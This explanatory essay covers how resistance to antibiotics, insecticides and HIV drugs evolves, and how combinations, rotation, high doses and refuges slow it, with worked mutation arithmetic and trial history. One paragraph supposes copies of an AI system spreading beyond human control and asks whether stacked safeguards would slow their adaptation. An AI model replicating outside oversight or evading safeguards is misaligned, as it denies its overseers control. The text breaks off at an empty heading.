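# Drug Combinations, High Doses and Refuges: How Resistance Is Slowed, and Whether the Same Methods Would Work Against Self-Replicating AI

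## How resistance evolves and four ways to slow it

Resistance is an inherited change that lets an individual survive and reproduce under a treatment that stops others of its kind. The individual can be a bacterium, a virus, a cancer cell, an insect or a weed, and the treatment can be a drug, a spray, or a toxin that a crop itself makes. Farmers have known about resistance for more than a hundred years, and synthetic insecticides made it far more serious: houseflies, malarial mosquitoes and body lice all evolved resistance to DDT, as Sudo, Takahashi and colleagues recount in *Optimal management strategy of insecticide resistance under various insect life histories* (2017). In medicine, resistance to a new antimicrobial drug can become widespread within two or three years, according to Raymond (2019), in *Five rules for resistance management in the antibiotic apocalypse*, and no drug or way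 of managing drugs has yet proved immune to it. Doctors and farmers can delay resistance, and they have four main methods: combination, rotation, high dose and refuge.

### One infection, one drug

A bacterium reproduces by copying its DNA and dividing in two. The copying is very accurate, but it sometimes introduces errors, called mutations. Most don't help the cell, but occasionally one alters the molecule that an antibiotic attacks, keeps the antibiotic from entering, or speeds up a pump that removes it. The cell's descendants inherit the change.

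In an example with invented numbers, a lung infection contains 100 million bacteria, ten of which carry a mutation that makes them resistant to a particular antibiotic. The doctor gives only that antibiotic, which is monotherapy, or treatment with one agent at a time. The susceptible bacteria halve in number every hour, while the resistant ones double. After twelve hours, about 24,000 susceptible bacteria and 41,000 resistant ones remain. The infection has shrunk by more than 99.9 percent and the patient may well feel better, but the drug doesn't work on most of the remaining bacteria. After another twelve hours, there are about 168 million bacteria, practically all of them resistant. This process is called selection, and it doesn't require any cell to change during the treatment, only that the drug kills one kind and spares the other.

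Resistance evolves more slowly in real infections, though sometimes only slightly. *In Vivo Evolution of Bacterial Resistance* describes a hospital patient with weakened immunity whose airways became infected with *Enterobacter aerogenes*. The first sample was susceptible to almost every antibiotic the laboratory tried. The patient then received imipenem, one of a class of antibiotics called carbapenems. Four days later, a new sample contained bacteria fully resistant to carbapenems and two other classes of drug. But another isolate from the middle of the treatment still responded to carbapenems, so the resistant bacteria had probably only partly taken over and were living alongside susceptible ones.

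A single drug very often cures a typical bacterial infection, as Woods and Read (2023) acknowledge in *Combination antimicrobial therapy to manage resistance*. They see a larger danger in bacteria living harmlessly elsewhere in the body, which are exposed to the same drug and can cause harm later. Still, treatment fails often enough to matter. In *Minimizing treatment-induced emergence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial infections*, 9.2 percent of urinary infections came back early even though the original bacteria were susceptible to the drug, and over 30 percent of all urinary recurrences had gained resistance to the drug prescribed. In *Clinical management of resistance evolution in a bacterial infection*, Woods and Read (2015) describe an extreme case, a patient with a chronic open infection that her doctors could not remove at its source. She died after it evolved resistance to the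 available antibiotics.

The invented example assumed that the ten mutants existed before the drug was given. Alternatively, exposure itself could cause resistance. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück found a way to distinguish the two possibilities, using the bacterium *E. coli* and a virus that kills it. Greenspan and Kukan (2024) explain the logic in *Historical Highlight*. Luria and Delbrück grew many small cultures separately, added the virus only at the end and counted the survivors. If the virus induced resistance, every cell would have about the same small chance of acquiring it, so the counts would be similar across cultures. If mutations arose at random during growth, the counts would vary widely, because an early mutant has time to leave many descendants. Over ten doublings, a mutation at the outset leaves up to 1,024 resistant cells, while one after the eighth doubling leaves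 four.

Many cultures had no survivors and a few had hundreds. The variance among small cultures ranged from 40.8 to 3,498, while repeated samples from one large culture gave variances between 3.8 and 27. This showed that the mutations had arisen before the bacteria met the virus. Luria and Delbrück rightly claimed this only for their own strain and virus. Perhaps half of all bacteria have a defense called CRISPR-Cas, which can acquire immunity from an encounter with a virus, but their strain lacked a working version. *Microbial interactions as key players* (Pittaccio, Knowles and Wheatley, 2026) still includes randomness in its definition of ordinary resistance mutations.

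### Resistance before the first dose and after it

An infection can contain resistant bacteria before treatment starts or acquire them during treatment. Bacteria can become resistant through a mutation or by receiving a resistance gene from another bacterium. Bacteria that are already resistant can also spread from another patient, or from elsewhere in the same patient's body, where they had been living without causing illness.

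*Mixed strain pathogen populations accelerate the evolution of antibiotic resistance in patients* (Diaz Caballero, Wheatley and colleagues, 2023) examines how much existing resistance matters, using 441 sequenced samples of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital lung infections, from 35 people in intensive care. Twelve carried more than one strain. Thirteen patients gave samples before and after receiving an antibiotic active against the bacterium, and among them resistance rose about 20 percent more in those with mixed strains. Selection of already resistant strains accounted for over 90 percent of the rise in multidrug resistance among the mixed-strain patients. That figure comes from only five people, and in two of them the resistant strains were found only in the later sample, so their earlier presence is inferred (on fairly good evidence in one case and weak evidence in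 the other). Resistance also evolved in patients with a single strain, but sporadically, through new mutations.

One such infection, in a patient in Seville, followed the same course as the invented example. Wheatley, Diaz Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid evolution and host immunity drive the rise and fall*, tracked *P. aeruginosa* in the patient's airways. It fell from over 10,000 cells per milliliter to fewer than 40 in the two days after treatment began, then grew back between the eighth and twelfth days of the study. Mutants with raised resistance to meropenem, one of three drugs given, drove the regrowth. Genetic differences between the samples showed that the bacteria all shared an ancestor from around the start of the study, so the mutants had arisen inside the patient. This dating is too coarse to show whether the first mutants appeared just before or just after the first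 dose.

In many cases, resistant mutants are more likely to arise before treatment than during it, because an infection is usually largest when treatment begins and each round of killing leaves fewer cells to mutate. *Propensity of selecting mutant parasites for the antimalarial drug cabamiquine* reaches this conclusion for malaria with a mathematical model.

### Mutation supply

How soon a resistant mutant appears depends on the mutation rate and the population size. The mutation rate is the chance that a given mutation, or any mutation, occurs when an individual reproduces, and the population size is the number of individuals reproducing. Their product is the mutation supply, the number of new mutants the population produces per generation. Mutation rate alone is therefore a poor guide. *Ecological effects of stress drive bacterial evolvability under sub-inhibitory antibiotic treatments*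 gives the example of a treatment that raises the mutation rate tenfold but cuts the population to a hundredth of its size, which would leave a tenth of the mutation supply.

The arithmetic works surprisingly well in a test tube. In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, about one cell in 3.94 billion became resistant to streptomycin without any exposure to it. At two to five billion cells per milliliter, a 0.2-milliliter culture would hold at most a billion cells, or about a quarter of a resistant cell on average. A 1.5-milliliter culture would hold 3 to 7.5 billion cells, of which roughly one or two would be resistant. The small cultures almost never recovered from the antibiotic, while the larger ones recovered about half the time.

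The supply of mutations matters even more when resistance requires more than one. Santos-Lopez, Fritz and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved resistance to a novel cationic peptide antibiotic requires high mutation supply*, exposed *P. aeruginosa* to rising doses of an experimental antibiotic, WLBU2. Every surviving population needed at least two mutations. When ordinary bacteria spent three days at a sublethal dose, each position in the genome mutated about 0.46 times on average across the whole population before the dose became lethal, and no population survived. A strain with a 116-fold higher mutation rate raised that average to about 53, and half of its populations survived. Giving ordinary bacteria ten days instead of three allowed more generations, which raised the average to only about 1.5, but two in five populations survived.

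A very high mutation rate can slow the evolution of resistance. Shibai, Izutsu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation*, evolved twelve high-mutation strains of *E. coli* against five antibiotics. Resistance rose roughly in line with the mutation rate, except in the strain with the highest rate, which often adapted more slowly, probably because of harmful mutations. A single resistant cell also doesn't guarantee a resistant population, because it may die by chance before it divides. *Stochastic bacterial population dynamics restrict the establishment of antibiotic resistance* found that lone resistant cells frequently die out even at drug concentrations that favor them.

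### The four methods

A combination exposes every individual to two or more agents at the same time, so that one agent kills the minority resistant to another. *Insights from agriculture for the management of insecticide resistance in disease vectors* calls this "redundant killing". Only individuals resistant to every agent survive, and these are extremely rare as long as no single change protects against several agents. In a model from *The many dimensions of combination therapy* (Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker, 2024), splitting a fixed total dose between drugs almost always limited resistance better than giving it all as one drug.

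Rotation also needs several agents but uses them one after another on a schedule. The minority resistant to the first agent is supposed to dwindle while the second is in use. This works only if resistant individuals reproduce more slowly than susceptible ones once the first agent is gone. Sometimes they do. *Rapid expansion and extinction of antibiotic resistance mutations* followed seven patients on ventilators and found that mutations against drugs no longer in use became rarer and in some cases vanished within days. But Raymond calls such disadvantages "unreliable servants" because further mutations often reduce them, and an early attempt to alternate drugs within tuberculosis patients failed because resistance did not fall quickly when a drug was withdrawn.

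Rotation does poorly in theoretical models too. In the insect simulations by Sudo and colleagues, it delayed resistance no longer than using one insecticide until it failed and then switching to the next, except where a single copy of the resistance gene gave little protection. They also cite a review of 16 theoretical papers, 14 of which favored combinations over rotation. Many field researchers still doubt that combinations are better, partly because combinations intensify selection while rotation relaxes it.

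The high-dose method can use a single agent. It is meant to kill partly resistant individuals along with susceptible ones, before the partly resistant ones can multiply and pick up a second, stronger mutation. The reasoning is that many more mutations protect against a weak dose than against a strong one. With fluoroquinolone antibiotics, mutations that give weak resistance are known to act as stepping stones to high resistance.

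A refuge is an area of untreated host plants where susceptible insects can survive and then mate with resistant ones. The susceptible insects are meant to far outnumber the resistant ones, so that nearly all of the resistant insects' offspring inherit one copy of the resistance gene instead of two. Those offspring die on the treated crop only if one copy protects them poorly and the dose is high, which is why growers of insect-killing crops combine high doses with refuges.

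### Where the methods conflict

*Resistance to bio-insecticides or how to enhance their sustainability* describes how the entomologist Georghiou sorted such tactics into moderation, saturation and multiple attack. Refuges are a form of moderation because they preserve susceptible insects. High doses are a form of saturation, and combinations and rotations are forms of multiple attack. These tactics can conflict, because moderation deliberately keeps susceptible individuals alive while a combination is meant to kill everything it reaches.

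A grower can kill as many pests as possible inside the field while leaving susceptible ones alive in a refuge outside it. The few survivors of a two-toxin crop then meet plenty of susceptible mates from the refuge. A patient's body has no separate untreated area, so the doctor has to treat less to spare susceptible bacteria. The reason to spare them is that they compete with resistant ones for food and space, not that they mate with them. *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria* tested this idea with *E. coli* in computer-controlled vessels, adjusting the antibiotic to hold the population under a ceiling. Resistant cells on their own soon exceeded the ceiling. The same number of resistant cells took significantly longer when they grew alongside as many susceptible cells as the ceiling allowed, but only if the ceiling was high enough.

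The objection to containment is that any of the susceptible cells it preserves may produce the next resistant mutant. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* models this risk alongside the benefit of competition from susceptible cells, and finds that neither containment nor aggressive treatment is always better. Containment does better when the patient can tolerate a large infection and resistant cells are already numerous. Otherwise, aggressive treatment does better. Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, find the same trade-off in the choice of dose, since a high dose reduces the input of new mutants but also frees existing ones from competition. The best treatment therefore depends heavily on how many resistant cells are present at the start. Doctors often do not know this number, because standard culture tests can miss resistant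 cells while they are rare.

Suppose that copies of an AI system spread outside human control and came to differ, so that some could get past a given safeguard and others could not. Would several defenses that a copy had to beat at the same time slow adaptation among the copies, as a combination of drugs can slow it in bacteria?

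## Why several resistance changes at once are so rare

The case for combining drugs is that the odds of resisting each one multiply if the two kinds of resistance are independent. Raymond gives an example in which one bacterium in a million resists the antibiotic rifampicin and one in 100 million resists a second drug, so only one in 100 trillion resists both. A tuberculosis patient has far fewer bacteria than that, so two drugs at once should kill them all. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy* (Colijn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) states that the number is usually between 100 million and 10 billion by the time the disease becomes evident.

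Raymond calls such calculations simplistic. They assume that several conditions hold, and they can understate the number of double mutants (cells resistant to both drugs) by a factor of hundreds, though the corrected number is still small.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument for combinations has seven premises:

1. Resistance to each agent is rare.
2. The changes are independent. No single change protects against two agents, and having one change doesn't make another more likely.
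3. Every individual meets all the agents at the same time.
4. An individual that resists only some of the agents gains nothing from it, because the others still kill it.
5. No individual waits out the treatment in a state in which the agents can't harm it.
6. No individual with ready-made resistance to all the agents comes in from outside, and none receives such resistance as a package.
7. The population is small relative to the inverse of the product of the resistance rates. If the rates are one in a million and one in 100 million, it must be much smaller than 100 trillion.

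If all seven hold, the population probably contains no individual that can survive, and the combination eliminates it.

Multiplying the two mutation rates gives a very small number only if each mutation is rare and the two arise independently. If one mutation protects against both drugs and arises once in a million divisions, the second drug does nothing to stop it. The multiplication also helps only if a bacterium needs resistance to both drugs to survive. A bacterium in a part of the body that one drug doesn't reach needs resistance only to the other, and a dormant one may not need resistance to either. Raymond says the drugs should ideally last about equally long in the body, since otherwise the longer-lasting one acts alone between doses.

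The premise about outside supply fails most obviously with plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. One plasmid can carry several resistance genes, so a cell that receives it can become resistant to several drugs in one step, however low the mutation rates are. This is one reason Raymond recommends combinations most confidently for infections in which resistance arises mainly by spontaneous mutation, and is less sure about them where resistant bacteria spread from patient to patient.

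### A worked example

Suppose an infection starts with one bacterium and grows to a billion. Resistance to drug 1 arises once in a million divisions and resistance to drug 2 once in 100 million. These rates are invented, but Colijn and colleagues give a range of one in a million to one in a billion for real tuberculosis drugs.

Each division adds one cell, so the infection goes through about a billion divisions. Those divisions produce about 1,000 mutants resistant to drug 1 and 10 resistant to drug 2. The chance that a single division produces both changes is one in 100 trillion, so by this reckoning only one such infection in 100,000 would contain a cell resistant to both drugs.

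The calculation above ignores mutants' descendants and the possibility that a cell acquires its two mutations at different times. To correct for both, assume that no cells die and that mutants grow as fast as the others. Let *N* be the final population size and *u*₁ and *u*₂ the two mutation rates. A mutant that appears when the population has *n* cells will leave about *N*/*n* descendants by the end. The division at size *n* therefore contributes *u* × *N*/*n* mutants on average, where *u* is either rate. Adding up all the divisions gives *N* × *u* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*), and the sum in brackets is close to the natural logarithm of *N*, ln *N*. For a billion cells, ln *N* is about 20.7, so the infection contains about 20,700 cells resistant to drug 1, not 1,000, and about 207 resistant to drug 2, not 10.

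The same method works for double mutants. When the population has *n* cells, a fraction *u*₁ × ln *n* of them already resist drug 1. The chance that the next division takes place in one of those cells and adds resistance to drug 2 is *u*₁ × *u*₂ × ln *n*, and the resulting double mutant again leaves about *N*/*n* descendants. Over all divisions this comes to *N* × *u*₁ × *u*₂ × (ln *N*)²/2. Cells that acquire the two mutations in the opposite order contribute the same amount, so the total is

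*N* × *u*₁ × *u*₂ × (ln *N*)²,

or about 0.004. This is some 430 times the simple product. Divisions that produce both changes at once add only about 5 percent more.

The corrected total also equals the population size times the two final fractions of resistant cells, 20,700 in a billion and 207 in a billion. So multiplying is legitimate as long as it uses these final fractions. Raymond's example does use fractions of cells, but putting rates per division into it instead would give an answer that is much too low.

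Resistance often slows growth, which further reduces the number of mutants. *Competing evolutionary paths in growing populations with applications to multidrug resistance* (Nicholson and Antal, 2019) analyzes this case. The fraction of single mutants then levels off near the mutation rate divided by the growth disadvantage. The last column of the table assumes that each change slows growth by 10 percent and that two changes together slow it by 20 percent.

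| Cells in an infection of one billion | Simple product | Counting descendants and stepwise mutation | The same, with a 10 percent growth cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant to drug 1 | 1,000 | 20,700 | 8,700 |
| Resistant to drug 2 | 10 | 207 | 87 |
| Resistant to both | 0.00001 | 0.004 | 0.0008 |

The expected number of double mutants per infection is 0.004, but fewer than four infections in a thousand would contain one, because a few early mutants with many descendants pull up the average, as in Luria and Delbrück's cultures. Without a growth cost, the expected number of separate occasions on which a double mutant arises is only about 0.0004 per infection, so at most about one infection in 2,500 would contain any.

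### Checks against models and yeast

Colijn and colleagues modeled the two main tuberculosis drugs, isoniazid and rifampicin, in an infection that grows from one bacterium to 10 billion. The mutation rate for isoniazid resistance was 2.25 × 10⁻⁸ per division. Multiplying that rate by the final population gives 225 isoniazid-resistant bacteria, while the formula above gives about 5,200. The average in their model was 5,000, but its agreement with the formula is partly luck, because the model differs from the worked example in two ways that have opposite effects. Bacteria in the model die as well as divide, so the infection needs more divisions to reach a given size and produces more mutants, but the mutants also grow more slowly than the other bacteria, which reduces their number.

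Colijn and colleagues put the chance that double resistance ever arises before diagnosis at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 3,000. Earlier estimates were around 1 in 10 million. With their mutation rates, stepwise accumulation alone would give about 1 in 30,000, so the deaths and extra divisions also matter. Many of these double mutants would die without leaving descendants, so the chance of finding one at diagnosis is about ten times lower than the chance that one ever arises. Colijn and colleagues also warn that the mutation rates come from the laboratory. If some of those mutations never occur in patients, all these estimates are too high.

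Other models keep the same basic form. *Evolution of resistance during clonal expansion* (Iwasa, Nowak and Michor, 2006) models a tumor growing from one cell, and with no cell death the model reduces to Luria and Delbrück's. *The Evolution of Two Mutations During Clonal Expansion* (Haeno, Iwasa and Michor, 2007) covers two mutations, and *Evolution of resistance and progression to disease during clonal expansion of cancer* (Durrett and Moseley, 2009) extends the analysis to any number. In Nicholson and Antal's model, the risk of double resistance is proportional to the product of the two mutation rates as long as the risk remains small. They applied this to two lineages of the tuberculosis bacterium. The product was 22 times higher in one lineage than in the other, which agrees with an earlier simulation that found a risk about 22 times higher.

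These models describe growth before treatment. Models of escape from treatment start later, with a population that will die out unless it produces a fully resistant cell in time. Nicholson and Antal note that the formula for the chance of escape by a given route in those models is very similar to their own, which multiplies the mutation rates along the route and divides by the growth disadvantages of the cells in between.

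Cells with two mutations can arise more often than the product of the two mutation rates predicts. Agier, Vittorelli and colleagues (2025), in *A transient mutational burst occurs during yeast colony development*, grew yeast colonies from single cells for 27 generations and looked for cells with two particular mutations. One made the cell resistant to canavanine, a toxic compound, and the other duplicated a large piece of a chromosome. Neither affected the rate of the other, yet cells with both arose 340 times as often as predicted. Agier and colleagues then simulated colonies in which mutations could accumulate step by step, and 95 percent of the simulated double mutants had acquired their mutations in separate divisions. Stepwise accumulation explained about a twentyfold difference and left a 17-fold excess, which they attribute to small groups of cells that mutate unusually fast for a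 few generations.

The 17-fold excess is based on 16 double mutants from 550 colonies, a small number but far too many to be due to chance. A second pair of mutations showed only a fourfold excess, based on two double mutants. If bacteria also had a 17-fold excess, the expected number in the worked example would rise from 0.004 to about 0.07. A combination would still succeed in most patients, but with a much smaller margin.

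### The same drugs, one after the other

Suppose a doctor gives the same patient drug 1 and keeps drug 2 in reserve. Drug 1 kills the susceptible bacteria and the 207 that resist only drug 2. The 20,700 that resist drug 1 survive, and after about 16 doublings there are a billion bacteria again.

Every cell in the regrown infection now resists drug 1. The regrowth took about a billion divisions, each with a one in 100 million chance of adding resistance to drug 2, so about 10 new double mutants have arisen. Counting their descendants, the infection contains about 100. The chance that none has arisen is about 1 in 22,000. When the doctor switches to drug 2, the drug kills every cell except the double mutants, which then grow back.

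Before treatment, the same two mutations were expected to occur together 0.0004 times. Giving the drugs in sequence raised this about 25,000-fold without changing either mutation rate. Few cells could become double mutants at first, because only about one in 48,000 resisted drug 1. Drug 1 then removed the competing cells, and the resistant ones became the whole population.

Giving the drugs in the opposite order is even worse. Only about 207 bacteria survive drug 2, but during regrowth each division has a one in a million chance of adding resistance to drug 1, so about 1,000 new double mutants arise. Switching drugs very early would prevent most of these mutants in either order, because a few thousand survivors produce hardly any. But at that point the patient is recovering, and the doctor has no obvious reason to change the drug.

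This stepwise process is also the standard explanation of tuberculosis that resists both isoniazid and rifampicin. One drug selects the first mutation, the mutants multiply, and another drug selects the second. Doctors now rarely prescribe tuberculosis drugs singly, so the explanation assumes that bacteria sometimes meet only one effective drug even when a patient is prescribed several. Many specialists have concluded that poor treatment causes multidrug-resistant tuberculosis. Colijn and colleagues accept that poor treatment matters a great deal, but their estimates imply that a small minority of patients carry doubly resistant bacteria before they take any drug. In those patients, even correct use of the standard drugs would probably select the resistant bacteria.

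Double mutants can also arise during treatment with a combination, because single mutants can divide before they die. If single mutants die at twice the rate at which they divide, the 20,700 cells resistant to drug 1 go through about 20,700 divisions before they are gone, and the 207 resistant to drug 2 go through about 207. Together they produce about 0.0004 new double mutants, roughly as many as arose during the whole growth of the infection. If they die only 10 percent faster than they divide, they produce ten times as many.

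Fast killing therefore reduces the risk, and so does stopping division. Colijn and colleagues find that when two treatments shrink the infection equally fast, one that prevents cells from dividing creates less risk than one that kills them. They use the same reasoning to explain why rifampicin resistance is much more likely to arise in isoniazid-resistant bacteria than the other way around. Isoniazid kills rifampicin-resistant bacteria quickly, before many of them can mutate again, but it has no effect on bacteria that already resist it. In their model, the chance that double resistance arises is as high as 1 in 10,000 during fully effective treatment, and as high as 1 in 2,500 when the period before treatment is included.

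### Fewer cells, or more changes

Woods and Read explain that a drug combination can suppress resistance in two ways. It may reduce the infection more effectively than a single drug would, which leaves fewer cells to mutate. It may also mean that a cell needs more changes to survive, or that fewer possible mutations would let it survive.

Reducing the number of bacteria reduces the supply of mutations only in proportion, but in the worked example, requiring a second change cuts the expected number of fully resistant cells from 20,700 to 0.004, a factor of almost five million. To get the same result with drug 1 alone, a doctor would have to start treatment when the infection had fewer than 700 bacteria, long before the patient had any symptoms.

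Nyhoegen and colleagues separate the effects more formally. The probability that treatment fails through new resistance depends on the number of resistant mutants that arise multiplied by the chance that each one establishes itself, meaning that its descendants don't die out while they are still few. When they compared one drug with two at the same total dose, about the same number of single mutants arose, but those mutants were much less likely to establish themselves under the combination. In the model, a resistance mutation lets a cell tolerate 28 times as much of one drug. Such a cell experiences only a twenty-eighth of the dose under monotherapy, but under the combination it still faces half a dose of a drug it can't resist. Double mutants could establish themselves under the combination about as easily as single mutants did under monotherapy, but they rarely arose.

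The choice of drugs affects both the number of mutants and their chance of establishment. Some antibiotics mainly stop bacteria from dividing, some kill them whether or not they divide, and some kill them only as they divide. Nyhoegen and colleagues got the best or very nearly the best results by pairing a drug that stops division with one that kills regardless of division, since this pair kept both factors low. Pairing a drug that stops division with one that kills only dividing cells did worst, because the first drug protects cells from the second, but it still did better than the best single drug.

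### What each added drug brings

In the formula, each further drug multiplies the expected number of fully resistant cells by its mutation rate times ln *N*. A third drug with a rate of one in 100 million would reduce the number in the worked example from 0.004 to about one billionth. That is the same proportional reduction as adding drug 2 to drug 1. But it would help far fewer patients, because only about one in 2,500 had a double mutant before treatment. The third drug becomes valuable if one of the premises fails, for instance if the infection already resists one of the other two.

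Nyhoegen and colleagues tested up to seven drugs in a simulated infection of 10 billion bacteria, again splitting a fixed total dose equally among them. With many kinds of drug, each addition raised the chance of success, although the gain became small beyond a certain number. With other kinds, adding a drug could lower the chance of success.

The difference comes from the dose-response curve, which shows how strongly a drug acts at each dose. On a shallow curve, half a dose has at least half the effect, but on the steep curves in the model, half of a low dose has only about a quarter of the effect. If two drugs with steep curves act on separate targets, so that their effects add up, giving both at half dose may therefore have only half the effect of giving one at full dose. If the drugs act on the same target and can replace each other dose for dose, splitting the dose does not weaken the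 effect, and in the model extra drugs did no harm.

The combination did worse than a single drug in two situations. The first was at doses just above the minimum needed to clear susceptible bacteria, where one drug at full dose could clear them but two drugs at half dose each could not. The second was at very high doses when the mutation rate was also very high, about one in 100,000. One drug at such a dose could control even the mutants resistant to it, but mutants resistant to both drugs, which the high mutation rate made common, could still grow under the combination. The loss could be modest. With no resistant bacteria at the start, a dose that gave one drug a 99 percent chance of success gave an equal mixture of two about a 96 percent chance. The choice between one drug and two mattered more if resistant bacteria were already present.

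A third drug helped greatly in that last case. With 10 billion bacteria and a mutation rate of one in 100,000 for each drug, even the simple product gives one expected double mutant, so two drugs are no longer enough for an infection of that size. The expected number of triple mutants is only 0.00001. Three or four drugs were therefore worthwhile against bacteria that mutate very fast, but against others the extra drugs added little or even made things worse.

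The model leaves out cross-resistance, competition between bacteria, and drugs that strengthen or weaken each other. It also keeps the total dose fixed. A doctor who can give every drug at full strength avoids the disadvantage of splitting the dose, though side effects may rule this out. Laboratory experiments generally agree that combinations slow resistance. Nyhoegen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from patients is less clear. A meta-analysis of 29 studies found no general effect on the evolution of resistance during treatment, but most of the trials were too small to detect one.

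## Tuberculosis and HIV, where combinations worked

Tuberculosis and HIV provide the clearest evidence from patients that drug combinations slow resistance. Doctors first treated each disease with a single drug, which failed within months because resistance evolved. Such failures became much rarer once doctors gave several drugs together.

### Streptomycin alone

Streptomycin, discovered in 1944, was the first antibiotic to work well against tuberculosis. Postwar Britain could afford only a little of it, and the government's Medical Research Council (MRC) used that supply for a randomized trial. Crofton (2004), who coordinated the trial at one London hospital, describes it in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*. The patients were 15 to 30 years old and had recent, fast-advancing disease in both lungs. Cards in sealed envelopes assigned 55 to streptomycin with bed rest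 and 52 to bed rest alone, the usual treatment.

After six months, 4 patients in the streptomycin group had died, against 15 in the other group. Over the next six months the death rates were similar, with 8 more deaths in the streptomycin group and 9 in the other. Crofton saw patients improve and then often get worse as their bacteria became resistant. Partly for this reason, the MRC stopped giving streptomycin after four months instead of the planned six. Resistant bacteria appeared in 35 of 41 cases, usually within two months, according to *Intermittent Dosage in the Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin* (Bignall, Clegg and colleagues, 1950).

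Laboratory work from the same years showed that treatment was selecting for resistant bacteria. Kerantzas and Jacobs (2017), in *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*, describe how Marjorie Pyle counted resistant bacteria in patients' sputum. In one patient, 1 in 88,750 bacteria were resistant at the start of treatment, and 1 in 367 were resistant five weeks later. Another investigator found that the number of resistant bacteria rose even as the total fell.

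The MRC first tried to prevent this by pausing streptomycin rather than adding a second drug. Resistant bacteria seemed to stay rare without streptomycin, which suggested that they might grow more slowly and die out during a pause. Bignall and colleagues randomly assigned 45 patients to streptomycin in alternate weeks, in alternate months, or every day (in one dose or four). Resistance appeared in 39 of the 45, and the pauses did not delay it. The groups had only 9 to 13 patients each, so the trial could have missed a small delay. But it did not support the idea that resistant bacteria would dwindle during a few weeks without the drug, an idea that rotation also relies on.

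### A second drug

In 1948 the MRC began testing streptomycin together with para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), a synthetic drug that Swedish doctors were already using. *Unravelling the 'Tangled Web'* (2015) describes how patients at eleven hospital centers received streptomycin, PAS or both. The MRC's full report, *Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin and Para-Amino-Salicylic Acid*, appeared in November 1950. After 120 days, 70 percent of the patients on streptomycin alone had streptomycin-resistant bacteria. Among patients on both drugs, the share was at most 9 percent, and it was zero for those who received streptomycin only every third day.

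A follow-up trial varied the dose of PAS. Five grams a day was enough to make patients better, but after five months 41 percent of them had streptomycin-resistant bacteria, compared with 7 percent of those taking 20 grams. Both groups took two drugs, so the number of drugs can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that the smaller dose of PAS did not reliably stop the bacteria that survived streptomycin.

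Isoniazid, introduced in 1952, was a cheap and effective tablet, but when given alone it led to resistance in 70 percent of cases after three months. The following year the MRC's trials committee advised doctors never to treat tuberculosis with only one drug. They soon began giving isoniazid, streptomycin and PAS together for a year or more, and relapse rates fell to as low as 4 percent.

Kerantzas and Jacobs explain this success by multiplying the odds of resistance to each drug, estimating that only one bacterium in 10¹⁵ would resist all three. For each of the three drugs, between 1 and 3 percent of patients in the 1950s had caught a strain that already resisted it. Adding a third drug meant that these patients still received two that worked.

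### What each of the four drugs does

According to *Nutritional Deficiencies and Management in Tuberculosis*, the standard six-month treatment today consists of two months of isoniazid, rifampicin, pyrazinamide and ethambutol, followed by four months of isoniazid and rifampicin. The drugs are not interchangeable. In *Medical management of genitourinary tuberculosis*, Kadhiravan and Sharma (2008) explain their roles using the bacteriologist Denis Mitchison's hypothesis that the bacteria in a patient live in several different states.

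Most of the bacteria are dividing, and isoniazid kills these fastest. Others are mostly inactive but have short bursts of activity, and rifampicin acts quickly enough to kill them during a burst. The other drugs do little in acidic places, such as dead tissue and the compartments where immune cells digest bacteria, but pyrazinamide works there. Mitchison also proposed a small dormant group that none of the drugs kills.

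Ethambutol only stops dividing bacteria from growing, and it is included to protect rifampicin from resistance. Pyrazinamide acts only in acidic places, so if a patient's bacteria already resist isoniazid, rifampicin is the only one of the other three drugs acting on most of the infection. *Integrated therapy for HIV and tuberculosis* likewise explains that ethambutol is added because the doctor may not know about existing resistance. Kadhiravan and Sharma cite advice to add it wherever at least 4 percent of new patients have isoniazid-resistant bacteria.

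In an ordinary infection, the four-drug regimen prevents resistance mainly because a bacterium would have to resist both isoniazid and rifampicin, not because it would need four mutations. Pyrazinamide shortens the treatment, and ethambutol is included in case the bacteria already resist one of the two main drugs.

### Why zidovudine failed

HIV stores its genes as RNA. When the virus infects a cell, an enzyme called reverse transcriptase copies the RNA into DNA, making many errors that nothing corrects. Zidovudine, which American regulators approved in 1987 as the first HIV drug, blocks this copying. The first HIV drugs led to resistance in nearly all treated patients within six months, and sometimes within weeks, according to *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance through models of temporal and spatial drug heterogeneity* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021).

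In 1996 Alan Perelson, David Ho and their colleagues estimated that a patient with untreated HIV produces about ten billion virus particles a day, and that an infected cell survives for only about two days. The virus population is therefore constantly replacing itself, and each replacement is a chance to mutate. Many doctors had for years thought of HIV as a slow infection, because patients can go a decade without symptoms.

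For a rough estimate of what this means for treatment, assume 100 million new infections a day, since most particles never infect a cell. Reverse transcriptase makes about one error per 30,000 letters, and each letter can change into three others, so any particular change occurs in about one infection in 100,000. Suppose that resistance to each drug requires one particular change. The middle column of the table counts only viruses that acquire all their changes in a single infection.

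The right-hand column also includes viruses that already had one or two of the changes. If each change slows growth by 10 percent, as assumed here, each kind of single mutant stays at about one infected cell in 10,000.

| Changes the virus needs | New mutants, all changes at once | New mutants, including stepwise changes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 a day | 1,000 a day |
| Two | One every 100 days | One every 5 days |
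| Three | One every 27,000 years | One every 80 years |

Before treatment starts, a patient with HIV already carries mutants resistant to any one drug. Two drugs give little protection, because an infection that has lasted for years will have produced mutants resistant to both many times, although most of them die out. With three drugs, most patients would never produce a mutant resistant to all three, but this depends on the assumptions. If a billion cells were newly infected each day, such a mutant would arise in a patient about every eight years.

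Zidovudine doesn't quite fit the first row, because strong resistance to it takes several mutations. But each mutation gives the virus some protection, so treatment with zidovudine alone can select for them one by one. Lamivudine, a later drug that also blocks reverse transcriptase, does fit, because a single mutation, M184V, makes the virus highly resistant.

### Three drugs at once

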